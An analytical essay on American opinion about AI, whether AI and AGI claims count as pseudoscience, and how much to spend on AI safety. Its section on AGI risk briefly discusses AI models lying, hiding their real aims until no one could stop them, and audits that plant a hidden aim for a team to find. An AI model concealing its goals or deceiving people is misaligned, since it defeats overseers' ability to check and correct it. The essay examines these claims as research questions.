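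Questions about opinion do produce larger percentages, but comparing surveys requires questions with matching wording. In the global survey that Lynch reports, 59% of people were optimistic about AI's benefits, while 17% of Americans told the Annenberg researchers that they expected a positive effect. Americans may be gloomier about AI than the rest of the world, but the different wording could explain some of the gap. Someone who looks forward to AI's benefits but expects more harm than good would count as an optimist in the global survey and a pessimist in the American one.

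### Whether people act on their worries

Quinnipiac found in March that AI use had risen as opinion soured, which is not what we would expect if worry made people avoid AI. In YouGov's February poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so some people must have used it without trusting it much.

The worry may still be sincere. Some people have little choice, because their employers expect them to use AI. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. Others may worry about what AI will do to the country but find it useful for writing emails, and one person giving up a chatbot wouldn't prevent mass unemployment. People also seem more careful when the stakes are higher. In AP-NORC's September poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue in the coming election, but only 10% to decide whom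 to vote for.

Data centres are a better test because local people can sometimes stop them. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 72% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported it. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. The 30% figure is surprisingly high, though people were again rating a subject that the pollster had raised.

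On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres almost everywhere. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

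The results show that the opposition in polls is real, at least in those places. People voted against the industry even though their towns could lose jobs and tax revenue, a risk they don't take when they answer a poll. But the places weren't a random sample. A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a company wants to build and opponents have already organised, so the industry's near-total defeat probably overstates how likely the average American town would be to vote against it.

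It is also unclear how much the votes were about AI. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, and many of them might have fought a steel mill or a chemical plant just as hard. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still vote against a data centre near her home. The votes are therefore stronger evidence of concern about the industry's local effects than about unsafe AI, and they provide almost no evidence about attention to AGI.

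A ballot measure is also a closed question, because it presents a subject that voters may not have been thinking about. For most voters, the result is more like Quinnipiac's 72% than Gallup's 1%. The exceptions are the residents who organised the campaigns, since they raised the subject unprompted. A few dozen such residents can put a question on a town's ballot but would hardly register in a national sample of 1,000.

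PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the national contests held the same day called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The remaining voters, roughly three in ten, were divided among all other issues, including health care, immigration, the war and AI. The same electorate could therefore reject data centres nearly everywhere it had the chance and still choose its representatives mainly for other reasons.

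## Whether AI or general AI is pseudoscience

AI research as a whole is not pseudoscience, although many of its published results are unreliable. General AI is harder to judge because it is a goal, which can't be true or false. But people also claim that general AI is near, inevitable, impossible or deadly, and we can judge whether they treat those claims as scientists would.

### How to tell science from pseudoscience

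*Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates how pseudoscience is more than bad science. A biochemist who botches an experiment and wrongly concludes that a certain protein is essential to muscle contraction has made a mistake. If she runs one sloppy experiment after another and always finds support for the same theory, which no other scientist accepts, she is doing pseudoscience.

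Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the best-known test for distinguishing science from pseudoscience. Under this test, a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would conflict with it. But astrology, one of Popper's own examples of pseudoscience, seems to pass, because it makes predictions that researchers have tested and refuted. Popper answered that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a refutation, which makes the test partly about how people behave.

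Other philosophers looked at what researchers do after a failure. Thomas Kuhn pointed out that a failed prediction gave an astronomer a puzzle to work on, perhaps with better measurements, while an astrologer could learn nothing useful from a failed horoscope. Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes by whether their new theories made surprising predictions that came true or merely fitted known facts.

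In 1983 Larry Laudan called the question of how to distinguish science from pseudoscience "uninteresting" and "intractable", and wanted philosophers to drop the word "pseudoscience". The philosopher Pigliucci quotes this verdict but disagrees with it. Laudan was at least right that no single criterion has won general acceptance. One researcher collected 70 criteria from 21 published lists. Yet scholars agree almost unanimously about particular cases, such as astrology, homeopathy and creationism.

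Under Hansson's later definition, a claim is pseudoscientific if it both conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available and belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present that doctrine as the most reliable knowledge on the subject. A claim's status can therefore change. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but someone who insisted today that it was exactly true would be promoting pseudoscience. Hansson also lists warning signs, including handpicked examples, experiments that others can't repeat, and tests that can only confirm a theory.

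Four practical tests follow from these accounts:

- Some possible result would count against the claim.
- The people who make the claim correct it when it fails.
- Its main terms are clear enough to measure.
- Other people can reproduce the results.

A young field may do badly on one of these tests for years without being pseudoscience, but a subject that fails all four has little claim to be a science.

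Popularity and funding can't replace the tests. Pseudosciences often have their own journals, conferences and associations, which the historian Naomi Oreskes calls "facsimile science", so a large number of papers alone doesn't prove that a field is scientific. Investors may also pay for something false if they expect to sell it. Unpopularity is equally poor evidence of pseudoscience, since most AI researchers once dismissed neural networks, which almost all leading AI systems now use.

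### Alchemy and the Lighthill report

Researchers made confident claims about general AI long before the term existed. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues quote this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) as an early example of a mistake they think the field is repeating.

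The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He thought AI researchers were reasoning like alchemists, who had real successes with chemicals and concluded that they could turn lead into gold. The researchers' programs did well on simple problems, then progress slowed, but they still treated the early results as the first steps towards human intelligence. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. He also argued that people use a vague awareness of the whole situation to decide what matters, and he didn't think a program could do this by following rules one step at a time.

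Seymour Papert of MIT answered Dreyfus with a long list of what he considered fallacies. In 1967 a chess program beat Dreyfus, who had stressed how badly computers played, but one game couldn't refute an argument about human thought. Dreyfus was also right to doubt the timetable. Simon had expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. Dreyfus was largely right about programs built on explicit rules, too. But researchers eventually turned to systems that learn from examples, which is the kind of response to failure that Kuhn expected of a science.

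James Lighthill's 1973 report, which led to the British funding cuts, divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and building robots as a bridge between the two. He saw value in automation and brain models but very little in building robots. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities grows too fast to search, so a method that works on a toy problem may be useless on a real one. With 30 choices at each step, looking four steps ahead means searching 810,000 sequences, and looking eight steps ahead means searching about 656 billion.

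John McCarthy, who had named AI, replied that researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion and were studying ways around it. He also thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main subject, intelligent problem-solving, whether in brains or machines. McCarthy had the better definition of the field, but Lighthill was right that its results fell short of its promises. This criticism didn't amount to a charge of pseudoscience, since Lighthill could find that AI had disappointed only because its researchers had made claims that could fail.

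### How AI research does on the tests

Most AI papers make falsifiable claims. If researchers claim that a program translates better than its rivals, others can compare the programs on the same texts. The field does worse on reproducibility. In 2018 the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen reported that, of 400 algorithms from papers at two leading conferences, only 6% came with code and about a third came with test data. Sharing code and data has since become much more common, partly because conferences encourage it.

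Even when the code is available, a result may not hold in other settings. Levine's *Cargo Cult AI* describes a neural network that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did worse on images from other hospitals. It had learned to associate the disease with irrelevant details, such as a metal token that staff placed on the patient. A related problem is leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training data, so a program seems to predict what it has partly memorised. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2023 that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields that use machine learning.

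Language models have made leakage harder to avoid, because companies train them on much of the internet, including many of the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix real software problems (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world*). The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82), including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

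Of these two faults, broken tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it. A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses some code that isn't public. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. But the new problems are also longer and harder, so the gap doesn't measure contamination alone. Researchers can't simply detect contamination and subtract its effect either, since a review of 55 studies found no detection method that was consistently reliable.

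Some companies have also privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better, and published only the best score. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves a score by 5 points, the best score will on average be about 9 points too high. Publishing only that score is a clear case of handpicked examples, one of Hansson's warning signs.

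Such problems are serious, but AI researchers discovered most of them and are trying to fix them. OpenAI stopped using a test on which its own models scored well. Other researchers showed that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models only because of how people had measured them. The field therefore corrects itself, though companies have a financial reason to correct an unflattering score faster than a flattering one.

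Research that companies keep secret is harder to judge. The philosophers Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen propose that a claim is scientific only to the extent that other researchers can access and evaluate it. By that standard, secret commercial research is pseudoscience even if its methods and results are flawless. This goes too far, because a measurement doesn't become false when a company hides it. "Unverified" is a better word, and it applies to much of what AI companies say about their unreleased models.

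Some uses of AI come close to pseudoscience. The Donders Institute's *Mixing psychology and AI takes careful thought* describes an algorithm, published in Nature Communications, that rated how trustworthy people's faces looked. Its creators thought they had merely trained it to see faces as people do, but critics saw a revival of physiognomy, the discredited idea that a face reveals someone's character. Predicting which faces people trust can be sound psychology, but an employer who used the algorithm to judge who is honest would be practising pseudoscience.

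In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest argue that AI researchers have a history of mistaking the things they build for theories of the mind. According to Radboud University, they worry that psychologists who use AI models as a shortcut may bring pseudoscientific ideas into psychology. A chatbot that answers a questionnaire like a person may produce the answers in a completely different way, so it can't by itself explain how people think.

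### Whether AGI means enough to measure

AGI does worst on the test of whether its terms can be measured. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that AI researchers disagree about what AGI means and even about "whether it means anything coherent at all". The AI Now Institute points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Profits can be measured, but they don't show whether a machine has general intelligence. A company could reach that figure by selling many narrow products, and a machine as intelligent as a person might never reach it if competition kept prices low.

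More basically, "general" has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks count and how much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states this as a theorem. Suppose a system scores 95% at writing, 90% at mathematics and 20% at repairing pipes. Its average can be anywhere from 20% to 95%, depending on how the tasks are weighted, so only its lowest score is guaranteed under every weighting. The paper concludes that any coherent claim about AGI has to name the range of tasks.

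Having to choose a definition before measuring AGI doesn't make the concept meaningless. Statisticians can't calculate the cost of living until they choose a basket of goods, so they publish their choice and argue about it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to do something similar for AGI with a framework of cognitive abilities. The danger is that people change the definition once they know the result. For example, a company could loosen it to announce success, or a sceptic could tighten it each time a machine passes.

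AI Now also objects that AGI's supporters can dismiss every weakness of today's language models, because AGI is by definition supposed to be something new without those weaknesses. This argument makes the claim immune to evidence, which is typical of pseudoscience. The institute's complaint that the idea serves company interests is a weaker scientific objection. Drug companies profit from medicines that work as well as from ones that don't, so a financial motive is a good reason to demand independent tests but not a way to predict their results.

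A vague goal can still guide sound research. "Curing cancer" is vague too, since cancer is many diseases and doctors can't always tell when a patient is cured. But a clinical trial can measure how many patients are alive after five years. Similarly, a researcher who hopes to build AGI can test whether a new method improves a model's memory, and her hopes don't affect the quality of the result. She goes wrong only if she reports a better memory score as a measured step towards AGI, because nobody knows how many steps there are, as Dreyfus argued with his example of the tree.

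Oddly, Popper's test also makes "AGI is impossible" a more scientific claim than "AGI is possible". A single working example would refute the first claim, but no observation could refute the second, because someone might always build AGI later. Sceptics still need an argument for their claim, because being falsifiable doesn't make it true.

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith have made the most sweeping of these arguments, first in a 2022 book and again in October 2026. They reason that a computer can only run mathematical models, that human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, and that nobody can adequately model such systems. They conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence.

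The mathematical core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 40%. The average across many players rises by 5% a round:

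½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a player who wins half of the rounds multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. She loses about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949), so nearly everyone goes broke even though the average grows.

Machine learning relies on new situations resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that past data don't represent, so a good test score doesn't guarantee future performance. They also answer two common objections. The first is that a theorem shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. The second is that the brain is a physical system, which a computer could in principle simulate. They reply that a simulation would need the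 starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) responds to Landgrebe and Smith's book by distinguishing the claim that we know of no way to model complex systems from the claim that no way can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, but he thinks their evidence, which includes the opinions of famous physicists, supports only the first. They offer no proof comparable to Alan Turing's, which derived a contradiction from the assumption that a program could decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

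Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect model, since people get by with very incomplete knowledge of the world. A self-driving car would be a success if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if it still had some. A machine also does not have to copy the brain to do what the brain does.

This reply seems right, and the newer paper doesn't overcome it. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They are also strict materialists, so they accept that a physical system can cope with new situations without a complete model of them. They would have to show why a computer can't do the same. The absence of a guarantee isn't enough, because people have no guarantee either.

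### The proof that learning AGI is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues make a narrower claim. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, but say they have proved that no one can create human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Imagine an engineer with perfect data on human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and she can have as many examples as she has time to collect.
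2. She wants a learning method that quickly finds a program whose responses are human-like slightly more often than chance. "Quickly" means that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the situation's description.
3. Now take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples from an unknown source and promises that either a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that, on standard assumptions, no method can solve it quickly in general.
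4. Suppose the engineer's method exists. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. The engineer's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, her method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI can't be inevitable and that today's systems are "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them properly. They imagine an engineer who has better data than any real company and a very low standard to meet, so they believe the real task is even harder than the engineer's.

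Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the first and fourth steps. In the first step, the engineer's method has to work on examples of human behaviour. In the fourth, it receives examples from any source, including examples unrelated to people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on securely encrypted data. The proof therefore shows that no method can quickly learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

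Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that computers can't feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although they already do. It would even show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

To repair the proof, someone would need to define human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One might argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results cannot be predicted from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the data could include the written steps, which might make the algorithms much easier to learn. Real learning systems also have inductive biases, built-in tendencies that suit some kinds of data. For example, a network designed for images learns from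 them far faster than a method that makes no assumptions.

The objection invalidates the proof as published but doesn't show that AGI is possible, as Guerzhoy himself says. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, so a company that calls it inevitable doesn't know that it is.

### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

Few results in any science do as well on all four tests as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that OpenAI published the solution on 8 September 2026 and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof, and anyone can run the check again. People still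 need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but after that the result doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

There were other successes too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder on LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

These results refute some specific criticisms. When GPT-4 was new, Levine wrote that AI models lacked the ability to reason abstractly. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", meaning text they have not seen before. The proof of an open problem is an example of such text. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if he is right, the AI agents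 had to produce a complete proof that no one had published.

The proofs are strong evidence that neural networks can do original work in one very hard subject, but much weaker evidence that they can do most of what people do, as AGI would. A program can check whether each attempted proof is correct, so thousands of agents can try ideas and throw away the failures. Medical diagnoses, business plans and the upbringing of a child can't be checked this way, and the answer may take years to emerge and still be disputed. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that mathematics has strict rules, unlike the complex systems their argument is about.

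### Forecasts of AGI

A forecast with a date and a clear definition can be proved wrong, as Simon's forecast about chess was, but a forecast that AGI is "close" is too vague for that. Most serious forecasts give probabilities and need a different test, because if someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, neither outcome will prove her wrong.

A record of many forecasts can still show whether a forecaster is any good. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and five of them happen. Her score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.41. Her overconfidence gave her a worse score than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time.

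AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters can only build a track record on other events, such as a model's score on a test by the end of the year. Predicting those events well may not make someone good at predicting AGI decades ahead. Small changes in the wording of survey questions also shift researchers' forecasts by decades, which suggests that many of them have no settled estimate. Surveys of these forecasts are sound social science about what researchers believe, but poor evidence of when AGI will arrive.

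People should change their minds when they learn something, so changing a forecast isn't a sign of pseudoscience. A forecast is suspicious if its predicted date stays five years away for decades while the forecaster's confidence never falls. Forecasters can guard against this by saying in advance what would make them move the date.

### Research on risks from AGI

Some research on the risks of AGI is ordinary experimental science. If researchers report that a model lies in a certain situation, others with access to the model can put it in the same situation and count the lies. Other work is mathematical. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general method can verify that every possible AGI is safe across all finite environments, and that even in one fixed environment the task can be too large to carry out. Like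 the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, these are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular system is impossible to check.

Claims about deception are harder to test. Suppose a researcher believes that an advanced AI would hide its real aims until no one could stop it. She counts misbehavior in a test as evidence of danger, but if a model behaves well, she suspects it of hiding something. Her theory is then unfalsifiable, like a horoscope, because no test result could change her mind.

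The theory could still be true, and researchers can make it testable. One team can train a model to have a hidden aim and ask another team to find it, without saying which of several models has been altered. Suppose the second team catches 80% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If it then examines a new model that had a 10% chance of hiding something, and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%:

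(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022

Good behaviour now counts as evidence of safety. But the calculation is only as accurate as the 80% figure, and an aim that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Warnings of existential risk may help the industry, as AI Now argues, but that has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Critics would do better to ask what evidence there is. Hansson writes that preventive measures can be legitimate when the evidence of a hazard is valid but insufficient, and that this differs from acting on no valid evidence at all. Experiments in which existing models deceive people are valid evidence that such behaviour can occur, but they do not yet show how likely a future system would be to cause a catastrophe, so someone who gives a precise probability for that is claiming knowledge that nobody has.

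## How much attention would be enough

The economist Charles Jones estimates that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. That is over $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026), and at least 200 times what the world spent on AI safety in 2025. But the right amount was zero in about a third of Jones's simulations, so the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Other standards give different answers.

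### Equal shares, stakes and expert opinion

The simplest standard is an equal share for every subject. Safety gets 8.3% of papers at the leading machine learning conferences, which would be an equal share if the field had twelve subjects. But someone could as easily divide the field into five subjects, which would make safety's share too small, or into fifty, which would make it too large. Equal shares also don't reflect how much each subject matters.

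Jones bases his standard on the stakes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so at which American agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. His simplest calculation multiplies three rough numbers:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

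The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 1% is the risk of extinction, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The result is the ratio of safety spending to consumption, so the country should spend a little under 2% of its income on safety.

This calculation places no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think an argument based on future generations would justify reducing the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government couldn't accept.

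In Jones's full model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP under the central assumptions, and an average of 8.1% across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. In the central case, Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero. Nobody has measured that effectiveness, so the 8.1% mostly reflects the ranges Jones chose.

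Jones's minimum of $310 billion is more than twice the high estimate for all AI research spending, so research alone could hardly use it all. Much of the money would have to pay for something else, such as slower development. Jones compares this spending to the response to Covid-19, when the United States "spent" about 4% of GDP by giving up economic activity.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". They calculate that even if the risk from AI were very low, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But that figure is the value of removing the risk, and nobody knows how to remove it, whatever the spending.

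Experts have also proposed specific shares. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Safety's present share is probably 1% to 5%. The paper also cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. Because that amount was fixed, it would fall to 2.5% of the company's total after three years if its computing power doubled every year.

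In the company that Gan models, capability research uses 50% of the computing power, serving customers uses 45% and safety research uses 5%. If safety received a third of the computing power used for research, its share of the company's total would rise to about 18% and capability research's share would fall to about 37%. On Gan's assumptions, progress in capability would initially slow by about 14%. Most AI researchers want society to give safety more priority, but that view is compatible with a share of 6% or 60%.

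### What one more dollar achieves

Donors usually care less about the ideal total than about where their next dollar would do the most good. Coefficient Giving created a framework for comparing problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the first two scale and solvability, and turns all three into quantities that one can multiply:

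good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying the factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good that an extra dollar does. The last factor, the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the budget, measures neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases a $100 million budget by 1% but a $10 billion budget by only 0.01%.

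A small budget therefore makes a problem look like a better use of extra money, provided that a given percentage increase does about as much good whatever the size of the budget. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, explains why this condition might hold for research. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally useful to solve. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each group of ten costs ten times as much as the one before, for the same benefit.

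The total benefit B then grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources R, and the value of an extra dollar is the slope of that curve:

B = k × ln(R) + a constant

dB/dR = k ÷ R

Here k measures how much good the work does, and each doubling of resources adds about 0.69k to the total benefit. If funding rises from $100 million to $400 million, it doubles twice, so the total benefit rises by about 1.39k. The value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter of what it was.

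There is some evidence for this rule. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown by about the same amount each year, while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. But he also cites a study in which the number of leading contributors to a young field grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If benefits follow the same pattern, a fourfold rise in funding only halves the value of an extra dollar. AI safety is a young field, so the logarithmic rule may exaggerate how quickly the value of extra funding falls there.

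The table compares two invented problems under the logarithmic rule.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed benefit of solving it completely | $1,000 billion | $100 billion |
| Assumed share that doubling the effort would solve | 1% | 1% |
| Assumed current spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| k (benefit of doubling ÷ 0.69) | $14.4 billion | $1.44 billion |
| Benefit of one more dollar (k ÷ spending) | $1.44 | $14.40 |

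Problem A matters ten times as much as problem B, but an extra dollar does ten times as much good on B. That advantage lasts until spending on B reaches $1 billion, a tenth of what A receives. Under this rule, a budget is therefore best divided between two equally solvable problems in proportion to how much each matters.

The same figures also give an absolute standard. Extra spending stops being worth its cost when the total reaches k, so ideally A would get $14.4 billion and B $1.44 billion. Both are neglected by this standard, B much more severely than A.

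Solvability is the weak point in this comparison. If doubling the effort solved only 0.1% of problem B, the two problems would tie. 80,000 Hours calls solvability the hardest factor to score, and it considers its scores so imprecise that even a thirtyfold difference in the result is a close call. By that standard, B's tenfold advantage is too small to choose B confidently.

### Objections to the framework

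A problem may have little funding because it is a bad investment. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* is an essay on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. It describes a hypothetical group of donors who all know the facts and share the same values. They move their money until an extra dollar does the same amount of good in every cause they fund. Any cause still without funding is then a worse place to give than the causes they fund.

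80,000 Hours accepts that a problem's neglect is a good sign only when others neglect it "for bad reasons". AI safety could plausibly be neglected for such reasons. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma: each thinks that slowing down alone would change little, so they all keep racing. A company would also bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

Returns can also rise before they fall. A campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it wins a majority, so the first few votes are worth less than the deciding one. 80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem. That is reasonable for a research field with hundreds of projects, but less so for political work on AI, where a treaty without one crucial signature may be nearly useless.

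The logarithmic rule also fails when a problem has a known total cost. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to create. Doubling the project's budget pays for 1% of the work if it has $10 million, and 10% if it has $100 million. Solvability is ten times higher in the second case and neglectedness ten times lower, so an extra dollar achieves the same in both. But Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it often follows a logarithm. Nobody knows what it would cost to make advanced AI safe, so the rule is a fair first guess for that problem.

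People can also define a problem to suit the answer they want. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of the larger problem. An advocate for AI safety could include every harm from AI in the stakes, then count only the 1,100 people at organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. A critic could count every paper on reliable software as safety work, then consider only the risk of extinction. Using the same definition for the stakes and the resources prevents this, but people can still disagree about which definition to use.

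More funding may not help if it pays for the wrong work. *Have we already lost*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the most ambitious technical research on AI safety has mostly not succeeded, and that the safety community has concentrated its effort in one company, Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports a related worry that donors from AI companies will favour work that suits their employers and avoid groups that want to pause AI. Some recipients try to protect themselves from such influence. For example, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

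These are good reasons to spend differently, but they don't show that the field has too much money. The logarithmic rule assumes that funders take the best opportunities first. If they have chosen badly, some of the best opportunities remain, and a grant to one of them would achieve more than the rule predicts.

The most serious objection is that attention may increase the danger, because legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable, as Gan notes. Some safety money has also gone directly to a developer, through a Coefficient grant to OpenAI that a commenter in a discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said "looks fairly terrible" in hindsight. If extra work speeds up the hazard more than it helps control it, k is negative and every further dollar does harm.

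The effect of spending on safety depends on whether safety research also advances capability. Gan models a case in which it doesn't and the extra computing power comes from customers. In that case, spending early on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, but the 25% is an assumption, so this isn't a forecast. In a separate case where safety research does advance capability, committing to a fixed share for safety in advance becomes more costly.

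### Short of money or short of people

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, October 2025) described efforts to reduce the risks from AI as "profoundly underfunded". Coefficient estimated that the grants it recommended to new donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as its main donor's marginal grants. But part of this advantage comes from who gives the money. For example, some conservative policy groups may not suit Coefficient's main donor, and many organisations want most of their income to come from other sources. Coefficient was also trying to attract donors, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

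Coefficient Giving's own spending has since grown quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. If all spending on AI safety doubled in a year, the logarithmic rule would halve the value of an extra dollar, unless the stakes or the opportunities had grown too. Coefficient thinks they have, because powerful AI now seems closer and because more capable models are useful for safety research.

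Coefficient now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, estimates that a new employee would direct over $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually sit unused for another year. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that most activities that could help, such as policy work in many neglected countries, have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications.

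One critic of the recruitment post named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that such groups may want other funders, may be waiting for a review, or may have less valuable uses for the money than other projects. If waiting for a review is the main reason, the shortage of grantmakers is causing a shortage of money at these organisations.

*Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026) is often relevant to this dispute but is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Asked to choose up to three of 14 areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy and policy came near the top. The much-repeated finding that talent limits the field more than funding comes from the organisers' reading of memos that attendees had written,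 not from a survey question. Commenters also objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended some of the memos to attendees.

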